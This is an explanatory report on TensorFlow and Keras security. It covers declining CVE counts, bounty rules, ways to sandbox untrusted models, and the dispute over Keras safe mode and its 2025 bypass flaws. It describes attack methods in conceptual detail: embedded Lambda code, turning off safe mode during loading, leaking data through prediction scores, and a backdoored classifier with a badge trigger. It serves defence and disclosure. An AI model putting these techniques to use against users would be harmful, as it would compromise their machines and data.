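| 2024 | None | 1 |
| 2025 | None | 2 |
| 2026 | None | 0 |

The two columns count different things, so they needn't match. According to OSV, the CVE for TFSA-2018-006 appeared only in April 2019, and similar delays may account for most of that year's seven CVEs. In 2022, some advisories described another instance of a bug that already had a CVE. For 2023, stack.watch lists two CVEs that are missing from the register, one of them about unpacking zipped models. The only CVE from 2024 is for an old bug that the developers had promised to fix in version 2.13.

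The recent figures are less reliable. For 2025, stack.watch lists the JSON crash and a bug that makes a compiled model return random results. CVELogic lists the second bug and CVE-2025-55559, a denial of service caused by a particular setting in a common image-processing layer, which brings the total to at least three. The count of zero for 2026 is wrong too, because NVD's *CVE-2026-2492* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records a TensorFlow CVE published on 20 February.

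The 2026 CVE also came from outside Google. MITRE's *TensorFlow HDF5 Library Uncontrolled Search Path Element Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) shows that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and discloses vulnerabilities, assigned it. The bug is in how TensorFlow looks for plugins for HDF5, a file format that Keras uses. Someone with limited access to a machine might be able to exploit it to gain another user's permissions. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-2492*, an anonymous researcher reported the bug on 11 March 2025, more than eleven months before it became public. The number of CVEs therefore depends on decisions by several organisations, not only by TensorFlow's developers.

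The new policy may well have contributed to the collapse in advisories, because most of the bugs in the register for 2021 and 2022 would no longer qualify if the developers stopped accepting bugs that need a crafted graph. But the advisories may have stopped before the policy changed. The developers rewrote it at some point between late 2022 and May 2024, and stack.watch dates nearly all of the 2023 CVEs to a few days in March of that year.

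The number of advisories also depended on a few very productive groups. Researchers at the Chinese companies Qihoo 360 and Baidu received credit for 176 of the 200 advisories in 2021. In 2022, one researcher at Brown University received credit, alone or jointly, for at least 36 of the 170, and TensorFlow's own developers found another 39. If three or four of these groups had moved to other software, the count would have fallen sharply whatever the policy.

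They may also have run out of bugs that were easy to find. *AIModel-Mutator* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) described how Baidu's team searched for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd inputs to see what breaks. Their tool changed a saved model's graph in ways that fit its structure, because TensorFlow rejected most randomly changed models as invalid. It tried values that programmers often forget to check, such as arrays with a dimension of zero. Once the developers had added the missing checks, the same method should have found fewer bugs.

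The collapse clearly doesn't show that TensorFlow has run out of bugs. On huntr, people went on reporting crashes that resemble ones from the register:

- In 2021, Google issued TFSA-2021-199 for a crash in `max_pool3d` when its window size was zero or negative. A report about a crash in the same op when the size was too large has the status "informative" and is dated April 2024.
- In 2021, Google issued TFSA-2021-173 for a crash in `SplitV`. A report of a crash in `split_v`, dated February 2024, is also marked "informative".

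These are only two pairs, and the later reports may have been weaker in ways their titles don't show. Still, the pairs suggest that the change was partly in which reports counted as vulnerabilities. Researchers who expect a rejection may also stop reporting bugs or publish them as ordinary issues, which would lower the count further without making the software safer.

### What the bounties pay for

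TensorFlow's developers now ask people to send reports through Google's bug bounty system. The rules for open-source software that Google had in place in September 2025 set rewards by the type of flaw and the importance of the project:

| Type of flaw | Flagship projects | Standard projects |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the code or packages that users receive | $3,133.70 to $31,337 | $1,337 to $13,337 |
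| Flaws in the software itself | $500 to $7,500 | $101 to $3,133.70 |
| Other security issues, such as leaked passwords | $1,000 | $500 |

Google pays its highest rewards for reports of ways to compromise the software supply chain, such as stealing the credentials needed to publish a TensorFlow package. One such attack could reach everyone who installs the package. Reports about low-priority projects earn nothing. The standard tier is typically for projects that are not in maintenance mode, so Google's decision to limit work on TensorFlow mainly to fixes could conceivably affect what it pays for TensorFlow reports.

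Flaws in the software qualify for a reward if they substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of users' data. Google's example is memory corruption in file parsers, which would include a malicious GIF that lets its sender run code. A bug that only crashes a server doesn't fit this description well, even when Google considers it serious enough for a CVE. The rules also generally exclude flaws that arise because someone else's program passes unchecked data to a function documented as needing checked data. TensorFlow's warnings about untrusted models and unsafe formats could therefore affect whether a bug earns a reward, as well as whether it gets a CVE.

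The bounty rules require less proof from reporters than TensorFlow's policy does. Google's reward panel evaluates each flaw by the most dangerous attack it can think of, even if the reporter missed it. Under TensorFlow's policy, the reporter is supposed to find a suitable benign model and attack it. This difference matters a lot for kernel bugs, because an attack the panel thinks of is of little use if the developers don't accept the bug as a vulnerability.

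These amounts may be out of date. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that Google was changing its bounty payouts and that rewards for individual bugs might fall, although Google expected to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

Outside researchers can't expect much from huntr either. Its page for the TensorFlow repository lists a reward of $0 at every severity level. Only one of the 18 reports listed there earned money, $75 for an insecure temporary file that Google recognised as TFSA-2022-027. The reporters closed three of the others themselves, and the rest have labels such as "informative", "not applicable" or "spam".

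### What users gain and lose from the narrower test

The developers don't explain the rewrite, but the rest of the policy suggests an argument for it. If a malicious model can already write files and use the network, the attacker gains little from a bug that crashes the same process. For many of the older reports, it's hard to imagine a realistic attacker. About a third of the 2022 report titles contain the word "CHECK", the name of a test in TensorFlow's C++ code that stops the program when a value is not what the programmer expected. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* includes a typical demonstration, a single Python command that gives `SobolSample` a list where it needs one number. Someone who can run that command can already stop the program in easier ways.

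The record of real attacks also favours the maintainers. *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* reports 432 CVEs since 2019, none of them in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It counts 260 with a public exploit, but many of these may be short demonstrations of a crash, like the one for `SobolSample`. Their absence from the catalogue is only moderate evidence, because it would probably miss a quiet attack on one research group's computer. But it would be surprising for none to appear there if hundreds were useful to criminals.

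Accepting all these reports created a lot of work. Under the older policy, the developers tried to apply each fix to every version up to a year old, publish new releases of those versions and write an advisory. Administrators then had to decide whether to install the update, and could easily miss an important alert among a hundred about harmless crashes. The problem is now worse for software projects in general. SecurityWeek describes organisations overwhelmed by reports produced with AI tools, and says that one programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, had stopped accepting new reports. Other projects have also tightened their rules. In January 2026, the maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, accepted a change by ngxson (2026), in *security*, that narrowed what they consider a vulnerability.

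Feng and colleagues, writing before the rewrite, thought crafted models made even trivial bugs in a framework dangerous, though they called malicious models an "open question" as a threat. They compared collections of models to app stores and noted that most small businesses download an existing model and adapt it. A malicious developer could publish a model in which even a normal input triggers a bug. They generated models for 66 known TensorFlow CVEs, so crafted models could reach many of these bugs in practice. TensorFlow's developers could reply that such a publisher doesn't need a bug, because documented ops are enough to do harm.

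That reply works for people who run models without protection, but it's less convincing for people who follow the developers' advice. Suppose that a company runs a stranger's model in a sandbox with no network and one empty directory. The model can use TensorFlow's file ops, but it can't read or write anything useful. A memory bug in a TensorFlow kernel could let the attacker run any instructions inside the sandbox and use them to look for a flaw in the sandbox itself. If there is such a flaw, fixing the kernel would have removed a step that the attacker needed. The developers tell users to assume that a model can run arbitrary code, so a well-built sandbox should survive this. Still, security engineers normally want more than one barrier, and the narrower test gives the developers less reason to fix memory bugs in kernels.

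The requirement for a production model can also exclude people who have a real problem. CVE-2023-25661 was a bug in the `Convolution3DTranspose` layer. The reporters built a one-layer model that worked normally but crashed on an input with a dimension of zero, and they said such a model could be deployed in real systems. The model isn't malicious, but it's a demonstration rather than one of Alphabet's models, and the bug causes a crash rather than memory corruption. A company that uses the same layer in an important service would presumably want to know about it. In its 2025 recommendations, Google itself advises people who publish models to invite reports of such problems. It suggests a security policy that defines what counts as a vulnerability, and lists out-of-memory errors among the things users might report.

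When the developers don't call a bug a vulnerability, users may lose the warning more often than the fix. The developers can still repair the bug, and some of those repairs will reach everyone in the next release. But the present policy no longer includes the promise to prepare fixes for versions up to a year old, and a company that can't upgrade quickly may have depended on it. An ordinary bug fix also doesn't trigger an alert in a vulnerability scanner. CERT/CC warned in its notice about Keras (CVE-2024-3660) that programs with older versions could still be exposed, which a busy administrator may not learn from release notes. The loss is small if the bug is a crash that only the model's maker can cause, but it could be much more serious if the bug corrupts memory and the administrator is relying on an imperfect sandbox.

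## How to run an untrusted model in a sandbox

In the older policy, TensorFlow's developers told users to "always" run untrusted models in a sandbox and gave one example, the Linux tool nsjail. The current policy doesn't name a tool, but links to Google's pages on sandboxing code, which aren't about machine learning.

Both versions leave most of the sandbox configuration to the user. With nsjail, a user can hide files and networks from a program, cap its memory and time, and block system calls, but has to work out which files TensorFlow needs and what the limits should be. By default, nsjail allows a program 4,096 MB of address space and 600 seconds. A large model may need more memory, and a prediction server has to run for much longer than ten minutes.

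Google's overview, *Sandboxing Code*, briefly describes nsjail, Sandbox2, gVisor, Minijail and Firejail but doesn't recommend one. Anyone who picks Sandbox2 has to write its rules, as Google's *Getting started with Sandbox2* explains. According to the overview, the hardest part of sandboxing is deciding "whether the risk warrants the effort". TensorFlow's developers have decided that it does for untrusted models, but they don't say how strong the sandbox should be.

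### Five layers of isolation

Most of these tools restrict a program's access to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles system calls. The Linux kernel is unrelated to the kernels that carry out TensorFlow's ops.

The easiest layer to set up is a separate user account with few permissions. If file permissions are set sensibly, a model running under this account can't read the owner's private documents or change the programs that start when the owner logs in. It can still read anything open to every account, use the network and fill the machine's memory.

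A container limits what a program can see and use on a machine. Linux hides the other files, processes and networks from it, and cgroups cap its memory and processor time. A model in a container can't open a document that the container doesn't include. But all the containers on a machine share one Linux kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) warns that a kernel bug affects all of them. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) lists seven flaws from 2022 to 2024 that let attackers escape from containers. One of them, Dirty Pipe, let an ordinary user write to memory that should have been read-only. Another, Leaky Vessels, exposed the host's files through a mistake in runc, the program that starts containers. Moore and Zenla sell a rival product, Edera, but these flaws are all in the public CVE catalogue.

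System-call filtering limits how much of the Linux kernel an attacker can reach. The operator lists the permitted calls, and Linux refuses the others or stops the program. This suits models well because harmless ones need few system calls. A classifier, for example, does not need to start another program, so the filter can block the call for doing so.

However, a filter can detect an attempt to open a file but can't reliably check which file, because the name is in the program's own memory and another part of the program could change it after the check. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that instead controls file access with Landlock, a Linux feature that limits a process to certain directories. The tool needs no administrator rights, but it isn't meant to withstand bugs in the Linux kernel, so an attacker who finds one in a permitted call can still escape the sandbox.

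gVisor adds a second kernel, a program called the Sentry, between the model and Linux. The Sentry handles most system calls itself and never passes one straight to Linux. According to gVisor, its developers wrote it in Go because that language prevents many of the memory errors that affect ordinary kernels. An attacker with a working exploit for Linux would first have to break the Sentry. The Sentry still depends on the host's Linux kernel, which is why *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates its isolation below that of a full virtual machine.

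A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own Linux kernel, and the processor's hardware helps separate it from the host. Firecracker, a program that runs microVMs, emulates only a few devices, so it gives attackers little code to exploit. An attacker who takes over the microVM's kernel needs another bug to get out, either in Firecracker or in KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Moore and Zenla cite attacks on Firecracker and on Kata Containers, a similar system, that abused how these systems forward operations to the host.

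### What the stronger layers cost

| Method | Start-up time (Wang and Zheng) | Full container start (Moore and Zenla) | Calculation speed, in test events per second (Moore and Zenla) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 6 ms | Not tested | Not tested |
| Firejail or bubblewrap | About 30 ms | Not tested | Not tested |
| Docker, an ordinary container | About 300 ms | 572 ms | 368 |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | 684 ms | 367 |
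| Kata Containers | Not listed | 1,913 ms | 367 |
| Firecracker | About 100 ms | 2,422 ms | 184 |

The two start-up columns differ most for Firecracker. Moore and Zenla timed everything up to a running container, while lower figures for Firecracker usually cover only the start of the virtual machine. They think calculations ran at half speed in Firecracker because their setup used its four virtual processors inefficiently. Kata Containers, which also uses virtual machines, was as fast as Docker, so virtualisation probably slows a classifier very little.

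gVisor doesn't slow down arithmetic either, because the processor executes a program's ordinary instructions directly. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports minimal overhead for a TensorFlow job that trains a small image network, even with the slowest of gVisor's methods for intercepting system calls.

The extra time comes from intercepting system calls. Engineers at Ant, the Chinese payments company, wrote in a post for gVisor (2021) that an intercepted call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native one. At that rate, a prediction that makes 1,000 calls would take about 0.73 milliseconds longer, or more if some calls also involve the host. The engineers also reported an overhead below 1% for 70% of their applications and below 3% for another 25%.

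Programs that mostly move data can slow down much more. In Moore and Zenla's test of a simple web server, gVisor took 220 milliseconds and Docker took 15. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents in healthcare, reports that sequential file reads took 20 to 40% longer with gVisor. A large SavedModel could therefore take noticeably longer to load, but once it is in memory, its predictions should be nearly as fast as without gVisor.

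A virtual machine's memory use may matter more than its speed. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the sandboxes that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses to train agents, reports that Firecracker virtual machines need more memory than containers and start more slowly. A service with thousands of rarely used models would have to either keep thousands of virtual machines ready or make customers wait for one to start.

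### A service for customers' models

Suppose that a company lets customers upload image classifiers as SavedModels and returns their scores. It gives each customer a separate microVM with one TensorFlow process. A small trusted program on the host, the gateway, passes requests in and scores out. All the figures in this design are illustrative:

| Item | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | A read-only disk with only this customer's model | The host |
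| Network | No network device | The host |
| Credentials | None in files, settings or environment variables | The company's setup of the microVM |
| Memory | 2 GB | The size of the microVM |
| Time | 60 seconds to load, 2 seconds for each prediction | The gateway, which shuts down the microVM |
| Tenants | One customer per process and per microVM | The gateway |
| Input | 150,528 numbers | The gateway |
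| Output | 1,000 numbers | The gateway |
| Other restrictions | An account with few permissions and a system-call filter | Linux inside the microVM |

The gateway doesn't need a network to reach the model because Firecracker offers a private channel between the host and the microVM. This is one reason *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker.

The customer's own software shrinks each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, which gives the 150,528 numbers. The gateway therefore never has to decode a picture. It checks the length of the input and sends it to the model. It then reads exactly 4,000 bytes back, treats them as 1,000 four-byte numbers and rejects an answer of any other length. If the model could return a more complicated object, a bug in the gateway's code for reading it might let an attacker escape the sandbox.

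The microVM must be running before TensorFlow loads the model, because loading can execute ops. An employee who loads an uploaded model on an office laptop, even just to inspect it, bypasses the sandbox.

If a malicious graph contains a `ReadFile` op with the path of an administrator's private key, the op fails because the microVM has no such file. The graph can still read its own weights, TensorFlow's libraries and some of Linux's records about its process, including the environment variables. Many services store passwords in environment variables, so the company running the model has to keep those passwords out of the microVM.

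If the graph tries to send a customer's photograph to the model's maker, it can't connect because the sandbox has no network device. Blocking only outside addresses would be weaker, because cloud machines can often obtain credentials from an internal address, which the graph might still reach.

Suppose a graph tries to exhaust memory by using `tf.tile` to repeat an array of one million four-byte numbers 1,000 times. The result would need 4 GB, twice what the microVM has. TensorFlow returns an error or crashes, while the other customers' microVMs keep their own memory. The gateway can restart the model, but it should stop retrying after a few failures. A softer limit might not be enough. Sandlock, for instance, counts the memory that a program requests. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for buggy code but recommend cgroups against deliberate attacks.

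A malicious graph could use a memory bug in an op's kernel to run the attacker's own instructions, which then make a system call that triggers a bug in the Linux kernel. On a host with ordinary containers, the attacker might then control the machine and every customer's model, but here they control only the Linux kernel of one microVM. The account restrictions and system-call filter inside the microVM no longer help, but the host still denies the attacker a network device, extra memory and write access to the model's disk. To go further, the attacker needs a bug in Firecracker, the host's Linux kernel or the gateway.

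### Problems that remain inside the sandbox

A sandbox can't detect incorrect predictions. The maker of a classifier for security cameras could train it to report an empty room whenever someone wears a certain badge. The model would still return 1,000 ordinary numbers on time, so the gateway would accept them.

The model also has to see the data it works on. In the design above, it can't send a photograph to its maker over the network, but it can hide information in its scores. Suppose a clinic uses a stranger's model and lets the public submit pictures to it. The graph could store details of one patient's picture in a variable. When the maker later submits a picture with a particular pattern, the graph could return those details, coded as small changes to the scores. Limiting the output to 4,000 bytes slows this down but doesn't prevent it. To prevent this, the clinic could start a fresh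 copy of the model for each person, though it would then have to start the model more often.

Giving a sandboxed model access to a GPU weakens its isolation. The model has to communicate with the GPU's driver, which is large, privileged software that gives attackers more code to exploit. Sharing the GPU also adds the risk of data leaks between tenants. A small image classifier can avoid both problems by running on a CPU, but a large model may be too slow without a GPU.

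Some jobs, such as training jobs that save checkpoints, have to write files and can't work with a read-only disk. The operator can give them an empty directory with a size limit and delete it afterwards. Sandlock can hold back a program's file changes until the user accepts or discards them. But any file the user keeps is as untrustworthy as the model that wrote it, so the next program to open it needs protection too.

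### A list of permitted ops

An operator could instead refuse any graph that contains an op not on an approved list. A checking program would read the graph without running it and compare the name of every op, including those inside branches and loops, with the list. An image classifier consists mostly of convolutions, additions and similar arithmetic, so its list could be short.

A list of forbidden ops would be much weaker than a list of permitted ones, because it would have to include every op that can reach files or the network, even the less obvious ones that Nabeel and Starov built a system of AI agents to find. A list of permitted ops would exclude these unless its author mistook one for harmless.

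In the older policy, TensorFlow's developers didn't explain why they still recommended a sandbox to people who use a list of permitted ops, but the rest of the policy suggests some reasons. Any useful list has to include `MatMul`, the op in their own example of an exploitable bug. This matters more now that the developers have narrowed their definition of a vulnerability, because they may no longer warn anyone about a bug that only a crafted graph can exploit. A list that permits `tf.tile` also doesn't stop a model from using up the machine's memory.

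The list also has to permit the ops that the models need. A text model, for example, may need to read a vocabulary file when it loads. The operator can reject such models, or permit an op that reads files and check every path it might use. Each new version of TensorFlow can also add ops or change existing ones. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that lists of permitted items offer strong security but need constant maintenance, and that users shouldn't rely on them alone.

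Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 300* describes a much looser check, in which a scanner flags SavedModels that contain ops outside TensorFlow's standard set. This could warn a user who has installed an unsafe extra library. But `WriteFile` is a standard op, so this check alone would not flag a graph that uses it to write a malicious file.

For the company in the example, a strict list of permitted ops would be practical because all its customers upload image classifiers. The list would stop most misuse of documented ops before the model ran, and the microVM would remain as a defense against attacks that exploit bugs. A service that accepts every kind of model would probably have to permit so many ops that the list would achieve little.

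### How Chrome isolates models

*Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, published by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, treats models like any other code in a memory-unsafe language. Such code has to follow Chromium's "rule of 2", which lets a component combine at most two of three dangerous properties: untrustworthy input, a memory-unsafe language and high privileges. A model that processes complex data from a website already has the first two, so it has to run in a sandbox with few privileges.

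Under the rules, developers should check the size and format of a model's input and turn off custom ops that might parse complicated data. If an attacker can control any part of the input, developers must assume that the attacker controls all of the output. They must therefore limit the output to a safe type, such as an array of decimal numbers, or process it in another sandbox. They should also limit the output's size.

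Chromium's developers have a separate rule for features that let websites supply their own models. A trusted process should manage these models and ensure they can reach only "the right set of operations". Chrome combines this list of permitted operations with a sandbox. If the browser can verify where a model came from, for example because it arrived through Chrome's update system, the developers consider it as safe as the rest of Chrome's code. Such a model may still need a sandbox if it handles dangerous data.

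Chrome users don't have to configure any of this. Chrome's developers can arrange that more easily than TensorFlow's can, because they control the program around the model and already had a sandbox for web pages. TensorFlow is a library that other people build into their own programs, some of which have good reasons to write files or use a network. Chrome's rules are therefore better evidence of what an application or hosting service can do than of what TensorFlow could impose on everyone.

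### How often users sandbox models

No published study appears to measure how many people run downloaded models in a sandbox. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people with experience loading or sharing models how comfortable they would be with several ways of loading one, but the published results don't show whether anyone would isolate the model first.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) provides the closest evidence on users' habits. It examined developers' discussions of `trust_remote_code`, a setting that lets a library run Python code that comes with a model from Hugging Face or a similar site. Many developers wrongly thought the setting only let the library read a model's description. Others didn't know which parts of a download would run or whether anything isolated them. Some mentioned sandboxes only because a hosting platform's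 restrictions had stopped their model from working. Most of these discussions weren't about TensorFlow, and people who post about problems aren't typical of all users. Still, the discussions suggest that many developers don't know enough about the risk to choose a suitable sandbox.

The effort probably discourages others from using a sandbox. Someone who already uses Docker on Linux can get a reasonable start with a few options: `--network none` removes the network, `--memory` sets a limit, and `--read-only` protects the container's own files. The model's directory must be made read-only separately. If gVisor is installed, `--runtime=runsc` runs the container under it. A researcher who has never used containers has to learn all of this first, then find out why a model that worked before can no longer save its results. Google now sells ready-made sandboxes for untrusted programs as a simpler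 alternative. In *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes*, Pei and Block (2026) advertise them and say that developers previously had to build complex infrastructure themselves. They are promoting a product, but their description is consistent with how many decisions TensorFlow's policy leaves to users.

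## The disagreement over Keras Lambda layers and safe mode

Keras has a setting called safe mode, a much simpler protection than a sandbox. It is on by default and is meant to block models that contain embedded Python code. Google has given different answers about whether it counts as a vulnerability when a model runs such code despite safe mode.

### How Python code gets into a model

A developer who wants a small custom step in a Keras model can wrap any Python function in a Lambda layer. For example, a photo classifier may receive pixel values from 0 to 255 but need values from 0 to 1, so the developer adds a Lambda layer whose function divides by 255. The function then travels with the model:

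1. Python compiles the function into bytecode, the compact instructions that its interpreter executes.
2. Keras saves the bytecode as text in the model's configuration. In the current `.keras` format, this is a file called `config.json`, inside a ZIP archive that also holds the weights.
3. When someone loads the model, Keras turns the text back into a working function.
4. Keras reconnects the layers and calls each one on a placeholder as it does so, which runs the function.

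An attacker could replace the function with one that copies the user's private files and then divides by 255. The classifier would still give the right answers, and the copying would start while the model was loading. Unlike a TensorFlow graph, this function can start other programs directly.

Keras 2.13, released in 2023, introduced safe mode to stop this. If a `.keras` file contains embedded Lambda code, Keras raises an error instead of loading the model. It doesn't examine what the code does, so it also blocks the harmless division by 255. A user who needs that model can set `safe_mode=False`, but the documentation warns that this may allow arbitrary code to run.

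The check had two large gaps from the start. Versions before 2.13 don't have it, and newer versions didn't apply it to models in the older SavedModel and HDF5 (usually `.h5`) formats.

### The 2024 notice and Google's objection

CERT/CC notified Google about embedded Lambda code on 10 January 2024. Keras 2.13 had already been out for months, so CERT/CC mainly wanted users to install it.

According to CERT/CC, Google thought the TensorFlow policy sufficiently covered the issue, which was "therefore not a vulnerability". CERT/CC still published its notice, VU#253266, on 16 April, and included CVE-2024-3660 to make the advice "actionable" for people who needed to update. The notice lists Google as "Not Affected", which would normally mean that a supplier's products don't have the flaw. But the notice also advises users to upgrade one of Google's products, so the label probably records Google's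 position rather than a test result.

CERT/CC based its argument on the difference between the explicit security policy in SECURITY.md and the implicit policy that users assume, under which a library runs only its own code and a model only computes predictions. It doubted that everyone in a fast-growing community of model users understood the written warning, and asked developers to bring both the software and the written policy as close as possible to what users assume. If a framework must allow embedded code, CERT/CC suggested forbidding dangerous language features, permitting only a safe subset of the language, or running the code in a sandbox.

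CERT/CC's notice gives Google's view in one sentence, but Google could also have argued that a Lambda layer is meant to run its author's Python code, and that nobody issues a CVE for Python because a downloaded script can delete files. It could have added that the project had already changed the default. A CVE that ends at version 2.13 also suggests that upgrading solves the problem, but according to CERT/CC's notice, newer versions don't check the older formats. An administrator who upgraded, saw the alert disappear and then loaded a stranger's `.h5` file would have been no safer than before.

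That last point is a good criticism of the CVE, but it doesn't show that users had been properly warned. The warning was in TensorFlow's repository, but Keras's developers work in a separate organisation, keras-team. Keras had no security policy of its own until November 2023, when *Add security policy* (Nacht, 2023) added instructions for reporting a flaw but nothing about the danger of models.

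The Keras security policy changed while CERT/CC and Google were still discussing the case, though the timing may be a coincidence. On 22 February 2024, *Security Awareness for users on Security Policy* (Joyce, 2024) added a long section of advice, much of it close to TensorFlow's. The section says that models can run code, but only under a heading about services with several tenants, and it doesn't mention Lambda layers or safe mode. It also says that none of its topics "are considered vulnerabilities of Keras". A month earlier, the policy didn't mention at all that a model might contain a program.

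The CVE took a long time to reach some of the tools it was meant for. PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-369* (2026), an entry in a database of Python package flaws, dates from 29 June 2026, more than two years after the notice. Many users had moved to a version with safe mode by then, though not necessarily because of the CVE. The three most downloaded versions of Keras in Digregorio and colleagues' count for three weeks of March 2025 all have safe mode. The new 3.9.0 came first, followed by 2.15.0 with 1.1 million downloads and 2.13.1 with 900,000.

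### How a CVE can go ahead without the supplier

Several hundred organisations can assign CVEs, including software suppliers, bug bounty sites and coordination centres such as CERT/CC. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020), which applied in April 2024, did not strictly define a vulnerability and mostly let the assigning organisation decide what counted as one. If a supplier considered something a vulnerability in its product, everyone else had to accept that. The rules did not require them to accept a supplier's denial, so Google's objection did not settle the matter.

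The current rules are in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August 2026. The organisation with the most suitable scope, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign a CVE. What happens if it refuses depends on whether the flaw is already public:

- If the flaw is public, a supervising organisation has to decide for itself whether it is a vulnerability. If it decides that it is, it must have another organisation assign a CVE within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.
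- If the flaw isn't public and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the person who wants the CVE has to go through a dispute procedure.

MITRE, which assigns CVEs as a last resort, also accepts requests from a flaw's discoverer when the supplier is unwilling to ask for one, but it must still find the claim valid. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, describe a recent case in which a supplier and another assigning organisation disagreed about a researcher's report. The other organisation eventually published the CVE.

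A supplier can also object after a CVE is published, which MITRE finds more common than a dispute before publication. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, if the objection is valid and the organisation that wrote the entry won't change it, the entry can receive a "disputed" tag. The entry stays in the catalogue, where scanners can find it.

The current rules don't treat documentation as a complete defence. Several of them bear on Keras:

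| Current rule | What it would mean for Keras |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability can violate an "explicit or implicit security policy" | CERT/CC can appeal to what users assume as well as to what developers wrote |
| An unsafe default setting should normally count, especially if it is surprising or poorly documented | This covers versions before 2.13, which ran embedded code by default |
| An assigning organisation may exempt a default that is both consistently well documented and widely known | Google can point to its documentation, but has more trouble showing that users knew |
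| A well-documented change from the default by an authorised user should not count | A user who sets `safe_mode=False` has accepted the risk |
| A way around an inherently imperfect protection should not count, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw | Google could call safe mode imperfect; a researcher could point to the specific flaw |
| If a case is still unclear after a reasonable effort, the organisation should assign a CVE | Close cases favour the person reporting the flaw |

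The CVE programme doesn't apply new rules to old CVEs, so the current rules don't settle whether CERT/CC was right in 2024. But their wording about implicit policies is close to CERT/CC's argument, and Google would find it harder today to rely on SECURITY.md alone. One rule, that deliberately malicious code is not itself a vulnerability, does favour TensorFlow's view of models. To get a CVE for an attack that uses a malicious model, someone therefore has to show a fault in the software that loaded it.

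### Four flaws in 2025

Before 2025, nobody had assigned a CVE to safe mode or the `.keras` format, even though there were flaws. Digregorio and colleagues found that the Keras developers had quietly corrected an unsafe way of loading weights in January 2025. Someone had reported it through huntr almost a year earlier, apparently without success.

Digregorio's team then studied the code by hand and found three weaknesses. Researchers at the software security company JFrog found overlapping ones independently. Google assigned all the CVEs that followed:

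| CVE | Weakness | Severity, out of 10 | First version with a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | A model could name almost any Python function on the user's machine, and Keras would run it | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| CVE-2025-8747 | A model could use one of Keras's own functions to download a file to a place the attacker chose | 8.6 | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9906 | A model could turn off safe mode while Keras was loading it | 8.6 | 3.11.0 |
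| CVE-2025-9905 | Keras ignored safe mode when loading an `.h5` file | 7.3 | 3.11.3 |

The first flaw existed because safe mode checked only for embedded code. A model's configuration also names the Python class or function to use for each layer, and Keras hardly checked those names. Instead of embedding code, an attacker could name a function already on the machine, such as one that starts other programs, and supply its arguments as if they were inputs to a layer. In version 3.9, the Keras developers limited these names to a short list of trusted packages, mainly Keras itself.

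Keras is a large library, however, and attackers can misuse some of its own functions. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025), published eight days after version 3.9, described the fix as partial for this reason. Its example was a utility that downloads files, which an attacker can use to run code indirectly, as with a file-writing op in a TensorFlow graph. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025) credits JFrog with the report and lists every version from 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 as affected.

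Digregorio's team extended this idea by building a model that turned safe mode off during loading, even though the user had left it on. Keras stores the state of safe mode in a setting that its own internal functions can change, and the model used one of these functions. Keras would then accept the embedded code that safe mode was supposed to refuse. The developers responded in version 3.11.0 by requiring that anything named in a model be a type of object Keras is designed to save and restore. They also blocked several utilities that attackers could misuse.

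The last of the four required no ingenuity to exploit. If a user loaded an `.h5` file with safe mode on, Keras never passed the setting to the code that read the file, so any Python code in a Lambda layer ran, and Keras gave no error or warning. CERT/CC had described this gap in April 2024, about 17 months before it got its own CVE.

JFrog concluded that patching individual flaws wasn't enough and recommended sandboxing and scanning. JFrog sells security products for models, but the sequence of fixes supports its view. Within months, researchers found two ways around the restriction introduced in version 3.9.

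### Google's answer and the Keras team's answer

Digregorio's team first sent the `.h5` report to Google's open-source security team, as it had with the others. This time Google marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The security team said it would no longer treat safe mode as a "security boundary", meaning a barrier whose failure counts as a vulnerability. It added that the panel judging reports had changed its mind while considering the previous case, and that "safe mode" was perhaps a poor name. In another exchange, Google's staff wrote that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible", because models are code.

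This is a reasonable judgement about safe mode in general. Keras has to turn a text description back into working Python objects, and Python has many ways to make harmless-looking objects do something else. A restriction strict enough to block all of them might also block many legitimate models. But fixing the `.h5` flaw was feasible. Keras only had to pass on a setting it already had, or report that it couldn't apply it.

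Google's security team also said it didn't speak for the Keras developers, who might see the matter differently, and referred the researchers to them. The resulting GitHub advisory, *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), includes the report the developers received. The reporter had already emailed the address in the Keras security policy and gotten no reply.

The reporter conceded that the behaviour was "somehow intentional", since the documentation said that safe mode applied only to the newer format, but objected that Keras accepted `safe_mode=True` and then silently ignored it. The reporter had asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they expected to happen. None expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The test was small and informal, but these colleagues should have been better than most people at spotting the problem.

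The reporter asked only for a clear error, but the Keras team extended safe mode to the old format in version 3.11.3, including the restrictions it had added after the earlier flaws. Google then assigned CVE-2025-9905, although its security team had declined to treat the problem as a vulnerability.

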